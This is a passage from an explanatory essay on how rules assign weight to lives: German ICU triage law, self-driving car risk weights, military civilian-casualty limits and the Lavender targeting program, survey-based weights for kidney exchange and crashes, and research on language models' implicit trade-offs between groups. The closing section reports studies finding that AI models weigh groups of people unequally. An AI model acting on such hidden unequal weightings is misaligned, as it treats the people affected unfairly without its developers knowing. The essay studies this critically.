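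The court accepted a patient's chance of surviving the present illness as a criterion, because it "does not rely on appraising the worth of a human life". It objected to ranking patients by expected long-term survival, because that would regularly put people with shorter life expectancies last and because doctors might underestimate how long a disabled person would live.

Ignoring later years in intensive care triage protects disabled patients with a short life expectancy, whereas the five-year cap in the UK's liver score hurts young patients. No choice of how far ahead to look is neutral between the two groups.

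DIVI's recommendations already said that disability must not count. But they treated frailty and serious additional illnesses as signs of a poor outlook, and the court found a risk that doctors might confuse a disability with an additional illness, or assume that someone who needs daily help is frail. The court was concerned that DIVI had borrowed a frailty scale that was developed for other purposes and took no account of disability. It didn't object to scales in general, since they can make urgent decisions faster and more consistent.

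The judges let parliament choose the remedy. It could set criteria, require several people to decide, make doctors record their reasons, or improve training. The judges held that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another but still lets parliament set rules for allocating scarce treatment.

### Section 5c

An early government draft would have let doctors take a ventilator from one patient for another if three specialists agreed. The health minister dropped that idea in 2022 after disability organisations objected. In December parliament added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act. *Germany*, a 2025 article from the Library of Congress, sets out its main rules, which applied when an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage:

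- doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival;
- they could not use disability, age or frailty as criteria;
- they could not withdraw intensive care from one patient to give it to another;
- two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

The law also made hospitals document and report these decisions. A patient's other illnesses could count in the decision if they substantially reduced the chance of surviving the current one.

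The ban on withdrawing care was especially controversial. It favours whoever arrives first, even when a later patient is more likely to survive. For example, a patient who has been on a ventilator for two days may now have a 20% chance of survival when a new patient arrives with an 80% chance. Moving the ventilator in a hundred such cases would save about 80 people instead of 20. The ban might even harm some disabled people, because a doctor who can't withdraw care later may be less willing to offer it to someone with an uncertain prognosis.

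The argument against removing the ventilator is that it is keeping Patient A alive, and a doctor who removes it ends treatment that might still work. Germany's Ethics Council warned in 2020 that this would be unlawful. Repeated reassessment also threatens people who recover slowly because of a disability, since they could lose the ventilator at each check. Many people found the idea intolerable in a country where doctors had once selected disabled patients for the T4 killings.

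### Why the court struck it down

Fourteen doctors, supported by the main German doctors' union, the Marburger Bund, challenged the law, arguing that it restricted their freedom to practise medicine and to choose treatment. The city-state of Bremen's medical chamber welcomed the result in Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), which reports that two of the doctors worked in emergency and intensive care in Bremerhaven. Edgar Pinkowski, president of the medical chamber in Hesse, went further than the doctors. He wrote in Hessisches Ärzteblatt's *Besser spät als nie* (2025) that no statute can ever regulate triage because each decision requires medical and ethical judgement about an individual.

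That argument would also rule out the recommendations doctors were already using, since those were general rules too. DIVI had itself complained in a July 2020 press release that the lack of legal certainty put an "unbearable" burden on doctors. The narrower complaint, that this particular law could force doctors to let more people die, is easier to defend.

In an order of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November, the court voided section 5c because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The court did not decide whether the rule itself was right. As the Library of Congress explains, the law interfered with doctors' occupational freedom, only a valid statute can justify such interference, and the constitution leaves rules of this kind to the states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The decision was retroactive, so legally section 5c had never existed, but it left in place the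 duty to protect disabled people that the court had found in 2021.

### What the states have done since

Two days later, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners called for uniform state laws, arguing that a person's survival must not depend on where they live. The states agreed with the aim but moved slowly. That December, Catrin Wahlen, a Green member of Berlin's parliament, asked the city government what it planned. It answered in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025) that the states were still discussing whether and how to act together, and it gave no timetable. Asked which interim rules applied in Berlin, it replied that the city had no intensive care shortage at the time.

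The state health ministers discussed triage at their conference on 10 and 11 June 2026. The minutes, Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), record that 14 of the 16 states proposed a resolution and none voted against it. The ministers agreed that Germany needs a law to protect disabled people and give doctors legal certainty. They commissioned a legal opinion that is supposed to suggest wording and assess whether the states can pass such a law themselves or whether it has to be federal after all. No state appears to have passed a triage law by early December 2026, almost five years after the court told parliament to act as soon as possible.

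### Barring a fact but not its effects

Even if the states copy section 5c word for word, a patient could still lose a bed because of a disability. Suppose two patients with pneumonia need the same bed, and one has a muscle disease that weakens breathing. Accurate forecasts give this patient a 50% chance of survival and the other 70%. Doctors can ignore the disability itself, but they still have to consider its effect on survival. In a hundred such pairs, the patient with the muscle disease would be denied the bed every time, although the difference in their chances of survival is 20 percentage points.

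Drawing lots would give patients with the muscle disease about half the beds. About 60 people would survive instead of 70, and 25 of the survivors would have the disease instead of none. Better training and more accurate forecasts can't remove this conflict between saving the most lives and giving everyone an equal chance at a bed, because nothing in the example depends on a mistake or a stereotype. They would help in cases like Patient B's, where the forecast is wrong.

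In its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, from April 2026, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of German disability organisations, calls for states to restore the ban on withdrawing care, prohibit frailty scales, and give hospitals specially trained representatives to speak for disabled patients in triage decisions. It accepts that additional illnesses may count when they directly affect the chance of surviving intensive care, but wants that chance used only as a threshold. Doctors would not be allowed to compare the chances of patients who each have a real prospect of survival.

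The paper doesn't specify how doctors should then choose, though a lottery would fit the rule. It also doesn't specify how large a real prospect has to be. If 10% is enough, a patient with that chance has the same claim as one with 80%. A hundred lotteries between two such patients would save about 45 people, while always treating the patient with the better chance would save about 80. A higher minimum would reduce that loss, but it would also exclude more of the disabled patients whom the rule is meant to protect.

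## Rules for imposing deadly risk: vehicles and weapons

Like hospital triage rules, the software behind self-driving cars and some air strikes relies on forecasts, weights and thresholds, but here they determine who is put in danger rather than who gets help.

### How a car chooses its path

A self-driving car's planning software works out many possible paths for the next few seconds, gives each one a cost, and follows the cheapest. It repeats this a fraction of a second later. The cost normally combines travel time, comfort and safety. To calculate the safety part, the software can estimate the risk that a path creates for each person nearby and add up the results:

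risk to a person = chance of a collision × severity of that person's injuries

safety cost = sum of (weight × risk) for everyone nearby

Any planner that works this way assigns a weight to each person, even if its programmers never thought about who should die in a crash. Programmers who simply add up the risks give each person a weight of 1, and those who count only the risk to the car give everyone outside it a weight of 0.

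In this invented example, a car with one passenger passes a cyclist on a narrow road, with a concrete barrier on the car's other side. The car can stay in the middle of its lane or move half a metre away from the barrier, towards the cyclist. Severity here means the chance that a collision kills the person.

| | Middle of the lane | Nearer the cyclist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of hitting the cyclist | 1 in a billion | 4 in a billion |
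| Severity for the cyclist | 50% | 50% |
| Expected cyclist deaths per billion passes | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Chance of hitting the barrier | 16 in a billion | 4 in a billion |
| Severity for the passenger | 10% | 10% |
| Expected passenger deaths per billion passes | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Total expected deaths per billion passes | 2.1 | 2.4 |

With equal weights, the car keeps to the middle, because moving closer to the cyclist would prevent 1.2 passenger deaths per billion passes but cause 1.5 more cyclist deaths. If the passenger's risk has a weight *w*, the two paths have equal weighted risk when 0.5 + 1.6*w* = 2.0 + 0.4*w*, which gives *w* = 1.25. A manufacturer that gave its passengers a weight of 1.3 would therefore sell cars that pass closer to cyclists, and people on the road would have no way to tell why.

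The car could also wait behind the cyclist, so the software has to weigh the risk of a death against lost time. At the American VSL of $14.1 million, the risk of passing in the middle of the lane costs about 3 cents. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, waiting for 20 seconds costs 11 cents, so the car overtakes. It would wait if the delay were only 5 seconds.

### Are these choices too rare to matter?

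Public debate has mostly been about crashes in which a self-driving car must hit one person or another. The Moral Machine, an online survey, asked people whom the car should spare. Many engineers object that these crashes are too rare to be worth programming for. A car with time to choose whom to hit usually has time to brake, and its sensors can't reliably detect a person's age or health.

That is a good reason not to write rules about whom to hit, but it doesn't apply to the weights in the example, which affect every overtaking manoeuvre. Over ten billion passes, the car would kill 5 cyclists and 16 passengers on one path, or 20 cyclists and 4 passengers on the other. Li and Okhrin (2025) similarly argue in *Learning to Drive Ethically* that attention to extreme cases can obscure everyday choices, such as how closely to follow another car or when to give way to a pedestrian.

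The rarity of dangerous moments does make driving programs harder to train. Li and Okhrin train one by trial and error in simulations based on recorded American traffic, where the risk is close to zero most of the time, so they make the program learn from its few dangerous moments more often. They also set its rewards by hand: 25 points for reaching the destination, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. They therefore had to decide that hitting a pedestrian was one and a half times as bad as hitting a vehicle, although a separate constraint limits the total risk to everyone so that the program doesn't simply trade these figures against one another.

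### Germany's rule against comparing people

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission, which published 20 rules in its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents. According to DPMA, Germany's patent office, it forbids "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, a principle also found in the German constitutional court's 2006 ruling on shooting down hijacked aircraft. But it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

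Parliament turned part of this into law in 2021, in section 1e of the road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). An autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that aims to prevent and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weight them by personal characteristics. The Library of Congress notes that these requirements take account of the commission's findings.

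The law doesn't repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a law firm's guide, points out that the law doesn't explicitly prohibit "quantitative assessments". It may therefore allow a car to steer towards one person to avoid five. The commission's rule is hard to code because software that reduces the expected number of injuries will sometimes direct danger at one person instead of several.

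The ban on using personal characteristics also limits how accurate a forecast of severity can be. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 20-year-old to die from the same impact, so a planner with an accurate forecast would try harder to avoid the older person. German law requires the software to ignore this difference in an unavoidable accident. More people may die as a result, but nobody is more likely to be hit because of their age. Helmets make injuries less severe, so a planner that could detect them would tend to steer towards cyclists who wear one. Whether a helmet counts as a personal characteristic is debatable.

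### Planners that share out risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that tries to distribute risk fairly. It forecasts the severity of harm from speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, and leaves out age, gender and quality of life. Mass makes a large difference. When a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 94% of the speed at which they meet, and the car's by 6%. Adding up everyone's risk therefore gives cyclists some protection even if the planner gives their risk no extra weight.

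The planner first rules out any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is possible. It then compares the rest by speed, comfort and four principles about risk:

- the average risk to everyone should be low;
- differences in risk between people should be small;
- the worst injury anyone could suffer should be as mild as possible, however unlikely it is;
- people who create a danger, for example by breaking traffic rules, should count for somewhat less.

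Each principle would give strange results by itself. Equality would favour a path that puts two people in serious danger over one that puts a single person in slight danger. The worst-injury principle can't choose between the two paths in the table above, because the worst outcome on both is hitting the cyclist. The responsibility principle resembles taking points away from liver patients who drank. Someone who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker, and the software can't distinguish the two.

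Averaging also creates an implicit rule that a person in danger counts for less in a crowd. The planner divides the total risk by the number of road users it has detected, then adds the result to its penalties for delay and discomfort. If a cyclist and the car are alone, this term counts the cyclist's risk at one half. If eighteen other people are standing safely nearby, it counts the same risk at one twentieth, so the danger to the cyclist does less to slow the car down. Geisslinger and colleagues average the risk so that the balance between the principles doesn't depend on how many people are around.

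They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes and compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk. Their planner greatly reduced the 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists, while the 100 highest risks to the car stayed about the same. But pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm in simulated crashes under both planners, though there were few crashes. The risk figures come from the same model that the planner uses to choose its path, so they show that the planner works as designed but are weaker evidence that it would make streets safer.

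The researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users never reacted to the car. They gave the other principles equal weights as an example, and argue that society should choose the actual weights.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise this planner for estimating every risk from the car's point of view. When the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, the planner has the car's route, but the other driver may not see the car coming. The researchers' own planner also estimates how uncertain other people are about what the car will do. In 683 simulated scenes, counting everyone's risk equally, instead of only the car's, raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Counting only the risk to others gave the worst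 overall result, because it put so much risk on the car. They had to set other people's uncertainty by hand, so the size of the benefit on real roads is unknown.

It is much harder to find out what commercial cars do. The Bundestag's research service describes Germany as a pioneer in regulating automated driving, but the German rule doesn't specify how to weigh a passenger against a cyclist, and its reference to personal characteristics arguably doesn't cover being a passenger. Manufacturers don't appear to publish the weights they use, and they have a commercial reason to favour passengers, since people tend to want a car that protects them first.

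### A limit on expected civilian deaths

Armies impose deadly risk on purpose, and some set a limit on it. Before a strike, their officers estimate how many civilians it will kill. If the estimate exceeds the limit for that kind of target, they must call off the strike or ask a more senior officer to approve it.

Such a limit implies an exchange rate between civilians and fighters. A limit of 15, for example, allows up to 15 civilian deaths for one fighter. If a strike on a junior fighter's home would probably kill seven relatives, a limit of 15 permits it, while a limit of 5 blocks it. Many strikes may kill far fewer civilians than the limit allows. But the true rate can also be worse than the limit implies, because some targets aren't fighters. If one target in ten is a misidentified civilian, ten strikes at the limit of 15 would kill nine fighters, the misidentified person and 150 other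 civilians, or about 17 civilians for each fighter.

International humanitarian law sets no such number. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. A commander has to make that comparison for each attack. Killing three civilians to reach a fighter of no importance could be excessive, even though three is far below a limit of 15. A fixed limit treats everyone in a category as equally valuable to the enemy.

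A numerical limit on civilian deaths is easier to defend when it only decides who must approve a strike. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) cites General Peter Gersten, who helped run the American campaign against Islamic State, as saying that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike that might kill 15 civilians. The limit was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander, and it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Low limits keep junior officers from making the gravest decisions alone. But officers may start to treat a strike below the limit as lawful without making the comparison that the law requires.

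### Two thresholds in Gaza

The investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister outlet Local Call relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They described a program called Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, and the list of them reached 37,000 names.

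The program had learned from data about known members, so it measured how closely a person resembled them. One source said the data also covered civil defence workers and employees of a Hamas-run ministry, which made the program more likely to mark civilians with similar patterns of communication. Phones also served as a proxy for people, so if a fighter gave his phone to a brother or son, the army could end up bombing the relative.

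According to the sources, the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names and found 90% of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 did not belong to either group's military wing. One senior officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, which could not catch men the program had marked by mistake. When the army ran short of targets, officers lowered the threshold, so a person could become a target without any change in the evidence about them.

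A second threshold limited how many civilians near the target a strike could be expected to kill. One source said the limit for a junior fighter was 15, and another said 20. The senior officer recalled that it dropped to 5 after the first week and later went up again. When the target was a commander, the army sometimes approved strikes that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. The sources disagreed about how long the high limits for junior fighters lasted. One said that the mass bombing of junior fighters stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs.

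The senior officer defended the system by saying that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument for fixed rules, since grief and anger can distort individual decisions. But the same emotions can also affect the people who set the limits. Another officer thought the permissive policy had "an element of revenge".

The New York Times reported a similar limit in December 2024. It had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped choose or check targets, according to Country News. *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters report on the investigation published by The Nightly, says mid-ranking officers gained the authority to order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. Previously, officers could sometimes risk killing up to five and, rarely,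 ten, according to The Jerusalem Post. Common Dreams reports that an order of 8 October 2023 allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total.

*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* also uses casualty records from Airwars, a London organisation that monitors conflicts. Airwars counted 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023 alone. This count is consistent with a high limit but doesn't prove one, because a strike can kill more people than officers expected.

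### The military's denials

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this account. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use any artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It called the program "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the military could attack. It said that analysts must examine every target independently and that each strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. The military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had followed the law. A senior officer told the newspaper that the leadership had believed Israel's existence was at stake.

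The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with footage of a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine. The speaker, who headed an Israeli military AI centre, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the reports unless the military gives access to its systems.

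The evidence for a limit of about 20 civilians is stronger than the evidence about how officers used Lavender. Two investigations reported the limit, and the military admits that it changed its rules. Officers could have had a limit and still assessed each strike individually, as the IDF says they did. The main dispute is therefore whether they assessed each strike below the limit or treated the limit as permission.

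### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human operator. Diplomats have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most participants wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. By midweek, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The treaty has 128 members, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

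Because the members decide by consensus, one state can block the rest. Supporters of a treaty kept weakening their proposal to win over Russia and the United States, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). They gave up the promise of a protocol and then any commitment to a binding result. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

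Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This would avoid the veto, but Russia and the United States joined neither of those treaties.

Even a binding ban on autonomous weapons might not cover a program like Lavender. Officers approved its targets and pilots dropped the bombs, so it falls outside a narrow definition of such weapons, even if the approval took only 20 seconds. To cover such programs, a treaty would have to regulate software that helps choose targets and specify what a person must know and check before approving an attack.

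## Weights taken from public surveys

Someone had to choose the weights in all the hospital, liver and driving software described so far. Some researchers propose asking the public. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whom to save first, but most people can say which of two patients they would treat. A computer can turn thousands of these answers into weights.

### From choices to weights

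Researchers show people pairs of invented patients, record whom they choose, and fit a model that gives each kind of patient a strength. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank players from the results of their matches:

chance that people choose A over B = A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

Suppose 80 out of 100 people would give a kidney to A rather than B. Only the ratio of their strengths matters, so A's can be set to 1, which makes B's 0.25 because 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Software that used these strengths as weights would count A four times as much as B.

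With more than two patients, the model usually fits the answers only roughly. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 63 of 100 people choose A over B, 72 choose A over C, and 58 choose B over C. The best-fitting strengths for A, B and C are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59.

A strength reflects how many people prefer one patient, not how strongly they do. Nearly everyone might choose a 40-year-old over an otherwise identical 41-year-old while thinking the difference hardly matters. If 95 out of 100 did, the younger patient's strength would be 19 times the older one's. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) also notes that a 90% preference for a young patient doesn't make that patient nine times as valuable to society.

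### A survey about kidneys

Many people who need a kidney have a relative who would give one but isn't a medical match. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors. Software searches for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney, and several sets often tie. Freedman and colleagues used survey weights to break the ties. (Other researchers have since put similar kidney choices to language models.)

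They first asked 100 people online which traits the rules should and shouldn't consider. Eighty said age should count, 53 named behaviour that affects health, such as diet or drug use, and 44 named general health apart from kidney disease. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total.

Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients. Each person judged all 28 possible pairs, which produced 8,092 choices. They took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per choice. The model gave these weights:

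| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
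| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

Freedman and colleagues' software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of swaps that reach that number, it then picks the one with the highest total weight. They didn't let the weights reduce the number of transplants because they never asked people to choose between different numbers of patients. They also don't read the weights as the value of a life, which would make one healthy light drinker aged 30 worth about 14 healthy light drinkers aged 70.

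In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the weights. All eight kinds of patient found matches at about the same rate without the weights, but with them, patients at the top of the table found a match nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O. A tie-break can decide whether these patients get a kidney.

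When the researchers kept the order of the weights but replaced their values with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, the results barely changed. The values can still affect which swap is chosen. Suppose one swap would help one patient of the first kind in the table and one of the last, and another would help two patients of the second kind. The first swap scores higher under the original weights, by 1.003 to 0.472, but the second scores higher under the evenly spaced ones, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases were presumably too rare to affect the totals.

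### Forty million choices about crashes

The Moral Machine, the online survey about self-driving cars, collected far more answers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a car's brakes had failed and the user chose which of two groups would die. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status.

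The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. All else being equal, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. People also favored women, the physically fit and those of high social status, but less strongly.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters with similar preferences. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern one is mostly Latin America, plus France and some places with French ties. MIT News reported that people in the Eastern cluster favoured the young less. A single worldwide set of weights would therefore overstate that preference in Japan, while separate national weights would change the value assigned to people when a car crossed a border.

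Awad and colleagues did not recommend that governments follow the results. They noted that favouring the young conflicts with the German ethics commission's rule against distinguishing between people by personal features. But they warned that a government that gives children no priority should expect a backlash when a car kills a child.

### Letting a model of the public vote

Noothigattu and colleagues, who included three of the Moral Machine's researchers, proposed using the answers to control cars. They took 18.25 million choices by 1.3 million people and described each possible outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or male athletes would die. For each person, they fitted the 23 weights that best explained that person's choices, then averaged the weights over everyone. A car would use the average weights only if it couldn't avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to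 do. It would then score each outcome and choose the one with the highest score.

To check the averaged weights, the researchers compared them with a vote among the individual models. Both methods picked the same outcome 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time when there were ten, so averaging loses little from the individual models. But those models may be poor, since each person made only about 14 choices, fewer than the number of weights the system fitted for them.

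Even a perfect model of public opinion could be morally wrong. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that this approach treats survey answers as a proxy for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that there is no agreed set of moral principles to program, so society's opinion is the best available approximation. Their reply supports consulting the public where people haven't agreed on a principle, but it doesn't justify overriding one they do agree on, such as not favouring the rich.

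### When people can choose equality

The Moral Machine also gave people no way to say that a trait shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans and Britons how to program cars. Some had to choose which group to kill, while others had the option of treating both groups equally. In the comparison between men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose saved women, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it.

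Awad and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing and the equal-treatment option didn't. Bigman and Gray had already tested a version of that option in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% to ignore status.

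In unpublished data from the Moral Machine, 585,531 users adjusted sliders after making their choices to show how much each trait should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common answer was equal treatment, although the same users' choices had favoured people of high status. The preference for the young remained strong. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where users left it.

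Both methods suggest that most people don't want a car to consider gender, fitness or status, even though a model fitted to forced choices gives each a weight. Their results differ on age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. The kidney survey also forced a choice, so some who picked the 30-year-old might have preferred a coin toss.

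Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that people mainly want the car to treat everyone equally by ignoring personal features. That doesn't settle how the car should decide, since it could choose at random, alternate or stay on course. Staying on course was the most popular option in their study. A hospital with a donated kidney has no equivalent option, because doing nothing would waste the kidney. It would need something like a lottery or waiting time.

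### What simple models leave out

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 Americans to explain their choices about who should receive a kidney. Three of the researchers had also worked on the earlier kidney survey. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a fixed weight per trait. For example, some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, when they thought the danger of staying on dialysis became serious. One thought it mattered whether a patient had children but not whether they had one or two. Others counted children only if they were young.

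A formula that adds a fixed number of points per child can't represent any of these views about children. Freedman and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each complete patient profile its own weight, but that works only when there are few profiles. Six traits with five possible values each would make 15,625 profiles and about 122 million pairs. A realistic survey therefore has to assume something about how traits combine, usually that each trait adds its points independently.

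Four of the 20 people changed their minds during the interview, and six said they were unsure of some answers. One chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A fitted model would count that choice the same as an easy one. A recorded choice therefore isn't always a settled view, though 20 interviews are too few to show how common such doubts are. Most participants thought AI could help with these decisions, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

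### Whose opinions the weights contain

Freedman's respondents were paid online workers, who may not represent the public, let alone kidney patients. The Moral Machine's users chose to take part, and their numbers ranged from 101 to 448,125 per country across 130 countries. If everyone's weights count equally in an average, the country with the most users has over 4,000 times as much influence as the one with the fewest.

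Statisticians can partly correct for an unbalanced sample, but even a perfect sample would reflect the public's prejudices. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) reports that in one crash scenario, 79% chose to save a homeless person over a dog, but only 63% chose to save a criminal over a dog. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those answers would make the criminal's strength 1.7 times the dog's. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if a survey forced people to choose between Black and white victims. The answers might well reveal racial bias, but few people would conclude that cars should copy it.

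Averaging can also leave a minority with less than proportional influence. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analysed the method of Noothigattu and colleagues for a simplified population of two groups, each of which agrees internally. In this model, the more a minority's values differ from the majority's, the smaller the share of disputes it wins. A 30% minority that disagrees with the majority on half of all pairs wins about 26% of the disputes, while one that disagrees on about five pairs in six wins only about 13%.

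The result is worse if people answer strategically. A majority can exaggerate its answers to cancel out the minority's, and Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two sides settle on fixed strategies. One alternative is to pick a person at random for each decision and follow that person's preferences. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying. But whether a patient lives could depend on which person the software happened to pick.

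### How defenders would limit the weights

Defenders accept many of these criticisms and propose limits, such as restricting which traits a survey may show. Freedman and colleagues left out race, which most of their respondents considered unacceptable, so their software couldn't learn a weight for it. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that leaving out race is itself an ethical choice. This means the survey can't be the only source of the rules, but it isn't a reason to include race.

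Letting the public choose the traits doesn't reliably exclude social worth. In Freedman's first survey, nine people wanted criminal records to count and four didn't, while seven wanted contributions to society to count and three didn't. The researchers left both traits out because few people had mentioned them. The American Medical Association's code forbids considering social worth regardless of public support.

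Weighting a permitted trait can also unintentionally disadvantage a group. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues describe a kidney program that gives priority to patients in better general health. Poorer patients tend to have more illnesses, so they would get fewer kidneys. The researchers suggest testing for such effects, revising the weights, and repeating until the results fit both moral principles and people's considered judgements.

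Another limit is to use the weights only to break ties, as Freedman and colleagues did. This guarantees that public opinion never reduces the number of transplants in a round of matching. Some of the people interviewed by Keswani and colleagues also wanted non-medical traits to count only as tie-breakers. The rule suits kidney exchanges, where ties are common. But the UK's liver software calculates scores to five decimal places, so a survey-based tie-break would almost never apply.

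Noothigattu and colleagues also argue that careless answers mostly cancel out when millions of people vote. This is true of random mistakes, but not of prejudices that many voters share. They address the problem better in a related project at a food charity in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff helped decide which organisations should get donated food. Many made up to 100 choices, and the resulting models predicted their answers with about 90% accuracy. These people knew the work and had thought about it, as participants in a good public consultation would. With so few voters, though, whoever selects them has a lot of influence over the weights.

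## How language models trade off lives

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a huge amount of text and then from training that rewards some answers over others. Neither step normally specifies how much each person's life should count, yet a model asked which of two groups to save will usually pick one. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much weight the model gives each group, as they do with people's survey answers. If the weights differ, its choices follow an implicit rule that its developer may not know about.

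### From one-letter answers to an exchange rate

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models by describing two outcomes and asking which the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". One outcome might be that 600 Christians survive a terminal illness, and the other that 500 Muslims do. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, because some models favour a letter.

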